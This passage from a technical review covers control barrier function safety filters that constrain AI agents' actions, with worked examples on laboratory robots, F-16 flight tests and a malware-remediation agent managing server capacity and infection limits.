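*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, describes a remedy for this. Before a command runs, the system logs the request, locks the equipment involved and records its state. It then simulates the whole operation and tests the result against the safety limits. If the test passes, the equipment acts under continuous monitoring, and the system then compares the outcome with the plan. A failure during testing or execution aborts the operation. The lock prevents two AI processes from issuing conflicting commands to the same equipment,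 and a similar lock on the fleet's spare capacity would have stopped the five agents from all using the same capacity.

Below these checks, *Safe-SDL* places a quadratic program that replaces an unsafe AI command with the nearest safe one, on dedicated hardware next to the equipment. Its worked example, however, uses rejection and replanning instead. When the AI proposes to inject a catalyst all at once, the simulation predicts that the reactor will reach 300 °C, so the system rejects the command and suggests slower addition. The AI then proposes to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

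*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no reactor measurements and reports no experiment with the filter. It supports its detailed design for filtering discrete commands mainly by citing other groups' systems and benchmarks on which AI models overlooked laboratory hazards. A closing note defers deployment results to later versions, so the paper gives no evidence of how well the design works.

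### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-based filter on VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. They completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, no one had used a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. VISTA can fly under AI control, but a human pilot flew all of these tests and tried to break the limits.

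| Limits in force | What the pilot did |
|---|---|
| Load factor, the force on the pilot, between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor |
| A geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft may not cross | Flew straight at it, then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it |
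| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once with the nose about five degrees down |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Tried repeatedly to violate them, in one test over ten minutes |

The filter did not solve a quadratic program. It mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

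To calculate h, the filter simulates the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin along the way, including a check that the turn ends safely. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. λ rises to one at h = 0, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. β sets how close to the limit this handover happens. The backup supplies 5% of the command when βh is 3 and 90% when βh is 0.1.

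This method avoids calculating the gradient of h, which is hard for a model with as many variables as an aircraft's. But λ depends only on the state, so near a limit the filter also alters safe commands, which a quadratic program would leave unchanged. In the tests, λ fell quickly once the pilot steered away. Blending would suit a remediation agent only for quantities such as isolations per hour, because a server can't be partly isolated.

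The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits, but its load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g, despite the reported 100% success rate. The filter only capped the load factor command, and its model of the aircraft's response was too simple to predict the overshoot. Singletary and colleagues say that a wider margin or a better model could remove it. The aircraft also bobbed gently at the altitude limits as control shifted between pilot and backup, and the filter sometimes intervened well above the floor.

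The tests show that a filter can keep an aircraft within limits when the controller is trying to break them, even if the filter's model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. They are weaker evidence that a filter would work on computer networks, because engineers have no equally reliable equations for predicting what a command will do there.

### Stalling and short-sighted corrections

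A filter that looks one step ahead can keep a system safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. The object heading for the wall stops three metres from its target and stays there, which is the right outcome because the target is unsafe. But a filter can also trap a system on the way to a safe target.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrated this with a quadratic program that combines a barrier condition with a softer requirement to approach a goal. In their simulation, a point had to pass a circular obstacle to reach the goal below it, but some trajectories stopped permanently on top of the obstacle. The program's formula for distance from the goal weighted sideways displacement six times as heavily as vertical displacement, so each small step around the obstacle counted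 as a step away from the goal. When they rotated the distance formula as the point neared the obstacle, every simulated trajectory reached the goal.

Later work on the combined program refined the remedies. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) finds every possible resting point and shows how to choose a parameter that removes the unwanted ones or keeps them near the goal. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to several barriers, which matters for an agent that must limit both outages and infections.

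A filter without any goal requirement can also leave a system stuck at an unwanted resting point. Mestres and colleagues prove that these points lie only on the edge of the safe set. While the filter is correcting an action, the margin h changes at exactly the permitted rate, −α(h). At rest the margin does not change, so α(h), and therefore h, must be zero. At such a point, the correction exactly cancels the motion that the controller's proposed action would produce. Changing the decay rate α does not move or remove these points. Mestres and colleagues also found filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit, and they give conditions under which suitable settings prevent this.

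A remediation agent can stall in a simpler way, by repeatedly proposing to isolate the next infected server when the filter does not allow it. At γ = 0.25, the filter rejects every further isolation once the fleet is down to 83 servers, and it continues to do so until other servers return. A retry limit would alert a person to the stall, although it would not resolve it.

Some tasks require the system to leave the safe set for a while. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can determine its position only in certain separate zones. If a filter never lets the drone leave the first zone, the drone can't reach a goal in the third. The paper's filter lets the drone leave as long as it can return to some zone within a set time, and switches to a backup controller when that time is about to run out. For a fleet, a similar rule might let the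 number of servers in service fall below 80 for at most ten minutes. The agent could then restart a large cluster, but the company would have to accept short breaches of its limit.

Small corrections can also add up to a large one. The barrier condition would let an agent isolate five servers on doubtful evidence in its first step but only three in the next, even if better evidence had by then identified five infected machines. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulations of a drone flying around two obstacles. They added up the squared difference between the requested and actual commands over 90 steps and averaged the total over 100 starting positions.

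| Filter | Average total correction | Average computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one step ahead | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| One step ahead, with a learned estimate of future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predicts 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter may change a safe command early to avoid larger corrections later. It still enforces the barrier condition at every step, so a poor estimate of those later corrections can waste effort but cannot make the drone unsafe. All the filters brought the drone to its goal, so the experiment shows wasted effort but doesn't show that a filter can stall the drone. The estimate assumes that the controller is fixed and always responds to the same state in the same way. An agent built on a language model may respond differently each time, so its designers would have to estimate future corrections for a range of possible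 proposals.

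## Describing a computer network as a state that changes over time

The fleet calculations so far assumed that the filter can predict the effect of each action, such as that isolating five of 100 servers leaves 95. The barrier's guarantee covers only the quantities included in the chosen state, and it holds only if the dynamics describe correctly how those quantities change. Engineers can take both the state and the dynamics of a car from physics. Position, speed and heading are enough for most purposes, and a century of measurements supports the equations that link them to steering and braking.

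No agreed equation describes how a computer network responds to a patch or an isolation order. The effect depends on which programs run where, which services call one another and who is logged in, and the next software release may change all of these. Designers therefore have to choose the state and find dynamics for it. Hammar estimates the dynamics from the digital twin, while *A Robust Control Framework for Malware Filtering* (2009) assumes a linear system and looks for the filtering policy that minimizes the combined loss of security and usability in the worst case. Others borrow equations from epidemiology.

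A poor choice of state can make a barrier useless even if the mathematics is right. If h depends only on the number of servers in service, a filter will allow any command that leaves enough of them running, including one that erases the customer database.

### Three descriptions of one network

| State | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers in service | Capacity, which monitoring software can count directly | Which servers are out, how busy the others are, and whether any are infected |
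| Share of machines infected | How fast an infection spreads and how much cleaning slows it | Which machines are infected, what they give access to, and what the intruder wants |
| A short list of true-or-false facts | Single events that matter, such as the theft of an administrator's password | Degree and speed, since one infected machine and 50 can give the same list |

The server count has the simplest dynamics, but its minimum still needs to change with demand, because 80 servers may be plenty at night and too few at midday.

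True-or-false facts suit a finite list of permitted actions, and filters for tool-using agents already use them. However, each added fact doubles the number of possible combinations. The six facts that Gao and colleagues' agent tracks allow 64 combinations, while 20 facts allow more than a million. A true-or-false fact also changes without warning, whereas a count of servers can approach its limit gradually.

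A filter can use all three descriptions together, with a separate margin for each limit. The infected share is the hardest to handle because the agent can only estimate it, and it can grow for reasons the agent does not control.

### A limit on infection

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model describes an infection that a machine can catch again after cleaning. This fits a machine that the agent restores without closing the hole the malware used. If I now stands for the infected share of the fleet instead of a count, the model is

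dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − (δ + u)I

Let I be the share of machines that are infected. Each infected machine attacks others at the rate β, and a share 1 − I of the machines is healthy. Infected machines recover without the agent at the rate δ, for example when their owners reinstall them, and the agent cleans them at the rate u.

Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 per hour. If the agent does nothing, the infection grows until new infections and recoveries balance, which happens when 1 − I = δ/β, or at 80% of the fleet. The company wants to stay at or below 10%, so h = 0.1 − I. The margin changes at the rate −dI/dt, and the barrier condition becomes

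−βI(1 − I) + (δ + u)I ≥ −α(0.1 − I)

Dividing by I and solving for u gives

u ≥ β(1 − I) − δ − α(0.1 − I)/I

On the edge, where I = 0.1, the last term is zero and the condition is u ≥ 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35 per hour. Ten of the 100 servers are infected, so the agent must clean at least 3.5 of them per hour. A direct count gives the same rate, because each hour the ten infect 4.5 others and one recovers without help, which leaves 3.5 for the agent to clean.

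With a decay rate α of 0.25 per hour, the required effort changes as follows.

| Infected share | Smallest permitted u, per hour | Servers to clean per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 8% | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 12% | 0.38 | 4.6 |

The condition begins to demand cleaning at about 4%. At 12%, outside the safe set, it demands enough to bring the infection back down.

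A stricter limit can mean less work once the infection is under control. Holding the infection at 5% takes a slightly higher cleaning rate per infected machine, 0.375 per hour, but only five machines are infected, so the agent cleans 1.9 machines per hour instead of 3.5.

Those cleanings must all be of infected machines, and each one takes a machine out of service. If each machine is out for four hours, 3.5 cleanings per hour keep 14 machines out at any time. The models in Barnes's test made about 0.43 wrong containments for every correct one. At that error rate, about 20 machines would be out, which is all the company can spare. The SIS equation leaves out this lost capacity because it returns a cleaned machine to service immediately, so the capacity margin has to account for it.

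*Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (2016) uses the same SIS model to derive a rule for adjusting the patching rate that eventually removes every virus from the network. Guaranteeing eventual removal does not limit how many machines are infected before then, and a control barrier function adds that limit.

### Segments that infect one another

A single infected share treats every machine as equally exposed to every other. Company networks usually have segments, groups of machines with restricted traffic between them. With xᵢ for the infected share of segment i, the model becomes

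dxᵢ/dt = (1 − xᵢ)(βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢₙxₙ) − (δᵢ + uᵢ)xᵢ

where βᵢⱼ is the rate at which segment j infects segment i. Each segment has its own limit Lᵢ, and its agent controls only uᵢ. The hardest case is a segment at its limit whose neighbours are all at theirs:

uᵢ ≥ (1 − Lᵢ)(βᵢᵢ + the sum over neighbours of βᵢⱼLⱼ/Lᵢ) − δᵢ

*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, Butler and Paré, 2026) derives this bound for a related disease model in which recovery brings immunity. The bound takes the form above as long as nobody is immune. Because of the ratio Lⱼ/Lᵢ, the agent must clean a segment faster if its neighbour has a higher infection limit. Suppose the limit is 2% for payment servers and 20% for the office computers beside them, with βᵢᵢ = 0.5, βᵢⱼ = 0.25 and δᵢ = 0.1 per hour. The agent must then clean payment servers at a rate of 2.84 per hour, so that a server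 stays infected for about 21 minutes on average.

A segment that cannot manage this alone needs its neighbours to clean more than their own limits require. Butler and Paré (2023), in *Collaborative Safety-Critical Control for Dynamically Coupled Networked Systems*, give a method for arranging such help. A neighbour's cleaning does not change segment i's infected share at once. It lowers the neighbour's own share, which then slows the growth in segment i. The condition therefore has to include the second derivative of the margin, where the neighbour's action first appears. Each node in the network, here a segment, then takes part in rounds of negotiation:

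1. It calculates the most it can contribute to its own safety condition, and so its surplus or deficit.
2. It divides any deficit among its neighbours, in proportion to how strongly their actions affect it.
3. Each neighbour checks whether it can meet all the requests it has received. If not, it chooses the closest action it can take and reports the shortfall.
4. The asking node passes the shortfall to neighbours that still have capacity, and the rounds continue until no deficit remains.

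Each node then picks the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise have taken. Butler and Paré prove that the rounds lead to at least one safe action for every node, provided that one exists, that each node's available actions form a closed convex range, and that no node receives conflicting requests. Requests never conflict in the infection model, since cleaning one segment cannot raise infection in another. They could conflict if the model also included capacity, because taking a database server offline for cleaning may stop services in the segment that requested it. The proof also sets no maximum number of rounds, which is a drawback for an agent that must act within seconds.

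Butler and Paré tested the method on three simulated populations, nodes 1, 2 and 3, with infection limits of 10%, 12% and 18%. Each had an internal infection rate of 0.5, a rate of 0.25 from each neighbour, a natural recovery rate of 0.3 and at most 0.75 of extra healing. With both neighbours at their limits, the bound above requires 0.825 of extra healing from node 1, which exceeds the 0.75 maximum. In the simulation, node 1 reached that maximum as its infection level approached 10%. Node 3, which had the loosest limit, applied no extra healing until it received a request from node 1. Its help kept node 1 within its limit, which node 1 would have exceeded without collaboration.

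One formula printed for this example appears to be wrong. Differentiating the paper's infection model gives (1 − xᵢ)βᵢⱼxⱼ for the effect of a neighbour's healing effort, but the paper prints xⱼ² in place of xⱼ. At an infected share of 18%, that would understate the effect more than fivefold. The apparent error doesn't affect the general theorem, but anyone who builds on the example should rederive the term.

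The method depends on neighbours doing what they agreed to. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (Butler and Paré, 2024) used the same three populations but cut every node's maximum effort from 0.75 to 0.6 partway through. With settings that let nodes wait until they were close to their limits, node 1 exceeded its limit after the cut. With more cautious settings it stayed within its limit, because it had requested more help than it needed and kept some of its own capacity free, but this meant extra work for its neighbours. The paper leaves malicious nodes to future work. They are a central concern in a security incident, since an intruder who controls a segment could make it agree to help and then not do so.

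In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026) let agents give up some of their own safety margin for a more important neighbour, much as a company might protect payment servers ahead of test machines. Each agent's weight is a priority setting divided by its remaining margin, so the weight grows as the agent nears its limit. They simulated two agents on a line that had to stay near the centre while a formation rule pushed them apart. Giving one agent 1,000 times the other's priority left it a wider choice of safe actions, and both remained safe. The weight is undefined when the margin reaches zero, so an agent in the middle of an incident would need a different formula.

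Samadi and colleagues also simulated three populations, and without noise, infections in all three stayed below their limits. One population did so with a maximum effort of 0.41, less than the 0.57 that the worst-case bound requires, probably because immunity built up before the worst case could arise. With random noise, infections occasionally exceeded the limits, but versions of the barrier with an added allowance for error kept them below.

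Butler and Paré (2023) also point out that cleaning loses its effect as infection nears zero, since there is nothing left to clean. They regard this as harmless because such a node is well inside its safe set, but the node can still violate the barrier condition. A clean segment beside heavily infected ones may lose margin faster than α allows, and cleaning cannot slow that loss. The designer must then choose a larger α or give the agent a way to block traffic between segments. Butler and Paré leave control over those links to future work, although adding a firewall rule is one of the most common containment actions.

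All these tests are simulations of disease models or moving agents. None involved malware.

### Do epidemic models fit real malware?

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, checked the analogy against WannaCry, a worm that encrypts files for ransom. They used records from 51 isolated virtual machines running a vulnerable version of Windows, and obtained 15 traces by changing how many scans the worm ran in parallel and how long it paused between them. They then compared four models on each trace, using a score that penalises extra parameters.

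SIS had the worst score in 13 of the 15 traces. The best model in 14 of them was an extension first proposed in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022). In this model, infected machines can become dormant and then active again before they recover permanently.

The poor score for SIS is limited evidence against the model, because Chernikova's group recorded each machine only once, at its first attack, so reinfection could not appear in the data. Their result supports using a model with lasting immunity when the agent patches every machine it cleans, but it does not establish which model is right when the agent restores machines without fixing the vulnerability.

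Dormant machines are a more immediate problem for a barrier. In ten of the 15 traces, the average fitted rate of going dormant was at least eight times the rate of waking. A filter that counted only machines seen attacking others could miss most of the infected machines and greatly overestimate the safety margin.

The fitted infection rates were also very uncertain. Their averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 per time step, and in every trace the standard deviation was more than half the average. Only five to ten machines caught the worm in each trace, which leaves little data for estimating four parameters. For some variants, different combinations of infection and recovery rates fit the same curve about equally well. In the fleet example, an error of 0.1 in β shifts the cleaning rate that the barrier requires at the limit by 0.09 in the same direction.

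An average can hide important differences in how a worm spreads, as the Conficker outbreak shows. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2015) studied this worm, which infected millions of computers from November 2008, using traffic that infected computers had sent to unused internet addresses on the first day. Conficker attacked random addresses, its own local network and ten neighbouring networks. By the paper's estimate, it directed 89% of its effort at random addresses, yet 84% of new infections appeared in networks that already contained an infected computer or were next to one. A model with a separate rate for each way of spreading closely reproduced the outbreak.

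Suppose the fleet has ten segments of ten servers each, and a worm spreads only within a segment. If one server in every segment is infected, the infected share is 10% and, at β = 0.5, the worm causes 4.5 new infections per hour. If all ten infected servers are in one segment, the share is still 10%, but there are no new infections. A barrier on the average share would require the same cleaning in both cases. The segment model distinguishes them, but it has many more rates to estimate.

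### Intruders who choose the next machine

Malware can also choose its targets based on where vulnerable machines are. *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) models such a worm on a network where it needs an average of 100 attempts to break into each protected host. Even when 80% of hosts had this protection, the worm's early spread slowed only slightly.

A human intruder may need only one well-chosen machine. Suppose an intruder controls one of 100 machines, the server that manages everyone's logins. The infected share is 1%, and the SIS model with β = 0.5 predicts about one new infection in two hours. But with an administrator's password from that server, the intruder could install ransomware on the other 99 machines in minutes. The margin would drop from nine machines to −90 in one step.

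Hammar models the intruder as an opponent in a game, with a strategy of its own, and includes persistent attackers who stay in a network for a long time. A barrier can adopt the same idea by requiring

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) for every move the attacker could make

This removes the need for an average infection rate, but the filter needs data on which moves are possible. The state should then count all the machines an intruder could take over with the access already lost, not just those already infected. If a stolen password gives access to 40 servers and the limit is ten, the margin is −30 even though only one server is infected. Revoking the password could raise the margin to nine. A margin based on infected machines alone would not change, because the revocation leaves the number of infected machines the same.

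The requirement can also be very restrictive. In a network where one administrator account has access to everything, any suspicion that an intruder holds its password puts the margin far below zero. The barrier condition would then push the agent to cut off access, causing disruption. Hammar's work provides no field data on how real intruders choose their targets.

### Why data theft is hard to measure

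Barriers are useful when harm builds gradually toward a limit, which is not true of data theft. A designer could set h to one gigabyte minus the amount of confidential data that has left the company, but losing a few kilobytes of passwords may do more damage than losing a terabyte of old photographs. With γ = 0.25, the condition would also allow 250 megabytes to leave in the first step, then a quarter of the remaining allowance. Losing a quarter of the spare servers can be acceptable if it helps contain an attack, but a steady leak of customer records is not.

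A theft is also permanent. An agent can return isolated servers to service and raise the capacity margin, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a file to an outsider. A theft is also harder to detect, because copying leaves the original untouched and encryption hides the contents of traffic, so the filter may not have a reliable value of h.

Computer scientists often treat confidentiality as a question of information flow. *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) uses one information-flow property, *non-interference*, and extends it to the spread of malware. For secrets, non-interference means that what an outsider can observe must not depend on the secret data. Checking it means comparing two runs of the system that differ only in the secret to see whether an outsider could tell them apart. A margin h(x) is computed from one state of one run, so in general it can't express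 non-interference.

A designer can still define h from a true-or-false fact, setting h = 1 while the data is safe and h = −1 after a theft. The barrier condition then forbids any action predicted to cause a theft, whatever the decay rate. This guards against the agent's own mistakes, such as opening a firewall port to the customer database, but does little against an intruder, whose actions the agent does not choose.

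Another option is to measure something that comes before the theft, such as the number of separate access controls between the nearest infected machine and the database. An agent could keep that number at two or more by isolating machines or revoking credentials. The barrier would guarantee at least two controls, but an intruder who knew of flaws in both could still reach the data.

Lost evidence poses a similar problem. Erasing an infected server can remove both the malware and the only record of how the intruder got in. A fixed rule requiring the agent to copy the disk before erasing it handles this better than any safety margin.

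## When no available action is safe

A company may choose any safe set, but a filter can enforce it only if, at every point on the set's boundary, at least one available action meets Nagumo's condition. Control theorists call such a set *controlled invariant*.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes *candidate* barrier functions from *valid* ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is positive only in acceptable states. It becomes valid once the designer has shown that it meets the definition of a control barrier function under the real limits on actions. In Kim's extreme example, an object touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. The object is still in the safe set because it has not yet passed the wall, but no limited braking force can stop it from passing the wall in the next instant. It is therefore circular to assume that a safe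 controller exists and then conclude that the system is safe. If no action meets the condition, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the safety theorem no longer applies.

### A limit the agent cannot hold

In the infection model, an agent had to clean infected machines at a rate of 0.35 per hour to hold a 10% limit. Suppose that reinstalling machines takes so long that the agent can manage only 0.3. Holding the infected share at a limit L requires

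u ≥ 0.5(1 − L) − 0.1

| Limit on infected share | Cleaning rate needed at the limit | Needed rate ÷ available rate | Can the agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.17 | No |
| 20% | 0.30 | 1.00 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.83 | Yes |

With ten of 100 servers infected, the agent cleans three per hour instead of the 3.5 needed to hold the count steady. The count therefore rises, initially by half a server per hour, before levelling off at 20.

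*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calls the worst value of this ratio along the edge the *invariance authority demand* and proves that a set is controlled invariant exactly when the demand is at most one. A demand above one measures how much more control the system needs. Here the company could raise its cleaning capacity by a sixth, accept a 20% limit, or slow the infection. A firewall rule that cut the infection rate β from 0.5 to 0.44 per hour would make the current cleaning capacity of 0.3 sufficient.

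A stricter limit would not help an agent that cleans a fixed share of the infected machines, because the infection still grows whenever it is above zero and below 20%. The only state within the 10% limit that this agent can maintain is one with no infection. A stricter limit did help the agent that could isolate three infected servers per hour, because it could isolate servers as fast as a small infection spread.

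The barrier condition gives late warning of this problem. At a decay rate of 0.25 per hour, the filter can find a sufficient cleaning rate until about 8% of the fleet is infected. By then, the breach is about four hours away, even if the agent cleans at its full rate. If the agent had cleaned at its full rate from 5%, the infection would still have passed 10% after 11 hours. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the edge of the set before checking whether the filter has a solution elsewhere.

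The filter can also have no solution even when the agent could stay within the limit. For example, with the 20% limit and a decay rate of 0.05 per hour, the condition requires a cleaning rate of 0.308 at 15% infected. The agent cannot clean that fast, although it could hold the infection at 20%. Any decay rate of at least 0.1 removes the problem inside the safe set. Lin and colleagues call this kind of failure *representational* infeasibility because it comes from the choice of h or α. The 10% limit is an example of *intrinsic* infeasibility, which retuning cannot fix.

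Epidemiologists face the same question when hospitals can treat only a limited number of patients. *Maintaining Hard Infection Caps in Epidemics via the Theory of Barriers* (Esterhuizen, Aschenbruck and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions on the parameters of a disease model that sort epidemics into four classes, from "comfortable" to "desperate". A company could make a similar check before deploying an agent if it had usable estimates of the infection and cleaning rates.

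### Two limits that conflict

Two barriers can each be valid and still leave no action that satisfies both. Suppose 84 servers are in service, nine of them are infected, and each infected server infects one more every hour. Both barriers use γ = 0.25.

The capacity margin is four and may not fall below three, so the agent may take at most one server out of service. The infection margin is one and may not fall below 0.75, so at most nine servers may be infected an hour from now. If the agent isolates four infected servers, the other five will become ten by then. It must therefore isolate at least five, but the capacity barrier allows only one.

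*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) calls conditions *compatible* in a state if a single action satisfies all of them. To test for this, they look for non-negative weights that make the action cancel out when the weighted conditions are added together. If the remaining sum is negative, the conditions conflict. If k is the number of isolations, the capacity condition is 1 − k ≥ 0 and the containment condition is k − 4.375 ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels k and leaves −3.375, so they conflict.

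Cohen and colleagues also prove that upper and lower limits on several outputs are always compatible if the controller can steer each output independently. Isolation doesn't meet this requirement because it changes capacity and infection together. Starting standby servers would give the agent a second means of control, but the theorem assumes that actions have no size limit, and a company has a limited number of standby servers.

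A larger γ postpones the conflict by an hour. At γ = 1, the agent may isolate four servers, which leaves 80 in service and ten infected after an hour, exactly at both limits. In the next hour, the agent may not take any more servers out of service, and the infections double to 20. The conflict was already unavoidable in the original state, because nine servers were infected and the agent could spare only four.

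A conflict between barrier conditions can still serve as a warning. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a team of robots can break a safety constraint only after some robot's barrier conditions have become impossible to satisfy together. Such a conflict makes the optimisation fail, so an operator alerted to every failure would know before the breach.

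### What slack and priorities give up

Many filters avoid having no solution by adding a *slack variable*, an amount s ≥ 0 by which an action may miss the condition:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) − s

The filter's objective includes a penalty on the slack s, so the filter uses slack only when the alternative is worse. For the 84 servers, suppose the filter chooses the number of isolations that minimizes the weighted sum of the squared shortfalls.

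| Rule | Servers isolated | In service | Infected after an hour | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity condition has no slack | 1 | 83 | 16 | Infection |
| Capacity shortfall weighs ten times as much | 2 | 82 | 14 | Infection |
| Equal weights | 4 | 80 | 10 | Neither, until the next hour |
| Containment condition has no slack | 5 | 79 | 8 | Capacity |

Giving one limit strict priority preserves its guarantee, if that limit can be met on its own, and gives up the guarantee for the other, while weighted slack gives up both. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that in programs that combine a barrier with a goal, slack ensures that a solution exists, but not that the solution is safe or makes progress. Adding slack only to the goal gives up only the guarantee of progress.

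*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses slack for uncrewed boats, which may start too close together or drift closer in wind and currents. The filter adds slack only to the conditions that prevent a solution, in effect enlarging the safe set just enough for a best effort. A high penalty on the slack makes the filter move the boats back apart quickly.

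Designers can recover a weaker guarantee if they can prove an upper bound on the slack. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) derives such a bound for robots and uses it to choose an enforced distance wide enough that the required distance still holds. Suppose a fleet's capacity condition never falls short by more than one server per step at γ = 0.25. The margin can then fall as low as −4, since 0.75 × (−4) − 1 = −4, so the company would have to enforce a minimum of 84 servers to keep 80. Raising the penalty on slack cannot remove the need for it when robots have limited braking or an agent has limited cleaning capacity.

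### Effects that arrive late

An ordinary barrier condition cannot restrain an action that affects the margin only later. Suppose a patch makes a server restart in the following hour and then stay out of service for tests. If the agent patches 30 of the 96 servers in service, the count is still 96 an hour later, so the condition is satisfied, but it falls to 66 an hour after that.

*High-order* barrier functions deal with this by placing a second condition on top of the first. In continuous time, Butler and Paré write the sequence as

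ψ₀ = h

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀)

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0

The quantity ψ₁ measures the margin by which the system meets the ordinary condition, and the action first appears in ψ₂. If h and ψ₁ both start nonnegative and the controller keeps ψ₂ nonnegative, then h and ψ₁ stay nonnegative. If the action takes longer to affect h, the construction needs more layers, such as ψ₃.

For the fleet, let W be the number of restarts due in the next hour and N the number of patches the agent installs now. The discrete version of ψ₁ is

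ψ₁ = h(next) − 0.75h(now) = 0.25h − W

or the number of restarts that the condition allows minus the number already due. With 96 servers in service and no restarts due, ψ₁ is 4, and an hour later it will be 4 − N. A second decay setting of 0.25 requires it to stay at three or more, so the agent may install one patch. A setting of one requires only that it not become negative, which allows four.

The guarantee covers fewer starting states than before. If 20 restarts are already due, only 76 servers will be in service an hour from now, however few patches the agent installs. A filter that could cancel scheduled restarts would still have a safe action available.

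High-order barriers do not remove limits on how strongly a system can act. Lin and colleagues simulated an object in a corridor between two walls, with a cap on its acceleration. In one run, a high-order barrier kept a fixed decay setting of 4. In another, the setting rose to 8 when the program first had no solution, which restored a solution only briefly. In a third, the object braked as hard as it could from the start. The object left the corridor in all three runs. The remedy was to subtract the stopping distance, v²/(2u_max), from the distance to the wall whenever the object moved towards it, where v is the object's speed and u_max is its strongest braking.

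Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, trace this idea to early work on cruise control, where the margin was

h = gap − required gap − (closing speed)²/(2 × maximum braking)

A car that is closing on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres of extra room, because the gap shrinks by that much before the speeds match. Where no formula exists, Mesbah and colleagues simulate the strongest available braking and subtract the predicted loss of margin. They tested this method in a simulation of aircraft stall prevention.

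### Between one action and the next

An agent that acts at intervals has to leave enough margin to last until its next action takes effect. If infections double every hour and no more than ten servers may be infected, an agent that acts every 15 minutes can safely leave up to eight infected. One that acts hourly can leave up to five, and one that acts every four hours must leave none.

A delay between decision and effect adds to the problem. Suppose six servers are infected, and an agent that acts hourly issues commands that take 20 minutes to reach the network. Without the delay, isolating one server would be enough, since the number still infected would grow from five to ten. During the delay, however, the number infected grows from six to about 7.6, so the agent must isolate three. Any list of infected servers it made at the start will also be missing one or two. The filter should therefore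 test each command against the state it predicts for the moment the command takes effect.

Kim advises engineers to state whether a safety claim covers every moment or only the moments when the controller samples. An infection that only grows is at its worst at the end of each sampling interval, so checking it then is enough. A service that fails and recovers within an interval needs a separate limit.

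### Keeping a fallback within reach

The examples so far suggest that it is more useful to know whether the system can still avoid crossing a limit than how far it is from that limit. *Backup* control barrier functions test for this.

1. The designer chooses a fallback, and a small *backup set* that the fallback can hold indefinitely.
2. The filter simulates the fallback from the present state for a fixed time.
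3. The state counts as safe if the simulated path respects every limit and ends in the backup set.

The filter then allows only actions that keep the system in states that pass the test. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains that at least one permitted action always exists, because the fallback respects the limits on actions and keeps the system in those states. The constant-altitude turn that Singletary and colleagues used on the F-16 was a fallback of this kind.

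For the fleet, the fallback could be to isolate every infected server at once, and the backup set could contain all states with no infections and at least 80 servers in service. If S servers are in service and I of them are infected, isolating the infected ones leaves S − I, so the test uses the margin S − 80 − I along with the limit of ten infections. With 84 servers in service and nine infected, this margin is −5, even though the separate margins for capacity and infections are still positive.

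The test also shows how long the agent can wait. With 88 servers in service and four infected, it can spend an hour gathering evidence. Eight servers will then be infected, and isolating them will leave exactly 80 in service, so the agent can't wait a second hour. This assumes that it can identify the infected servers. At the error rate of the models in Barnes's test, the agent would isolate three or four healthy servers along with the eight infected ones, leaving about 77 in service. The simulated fallback has to include such errors.

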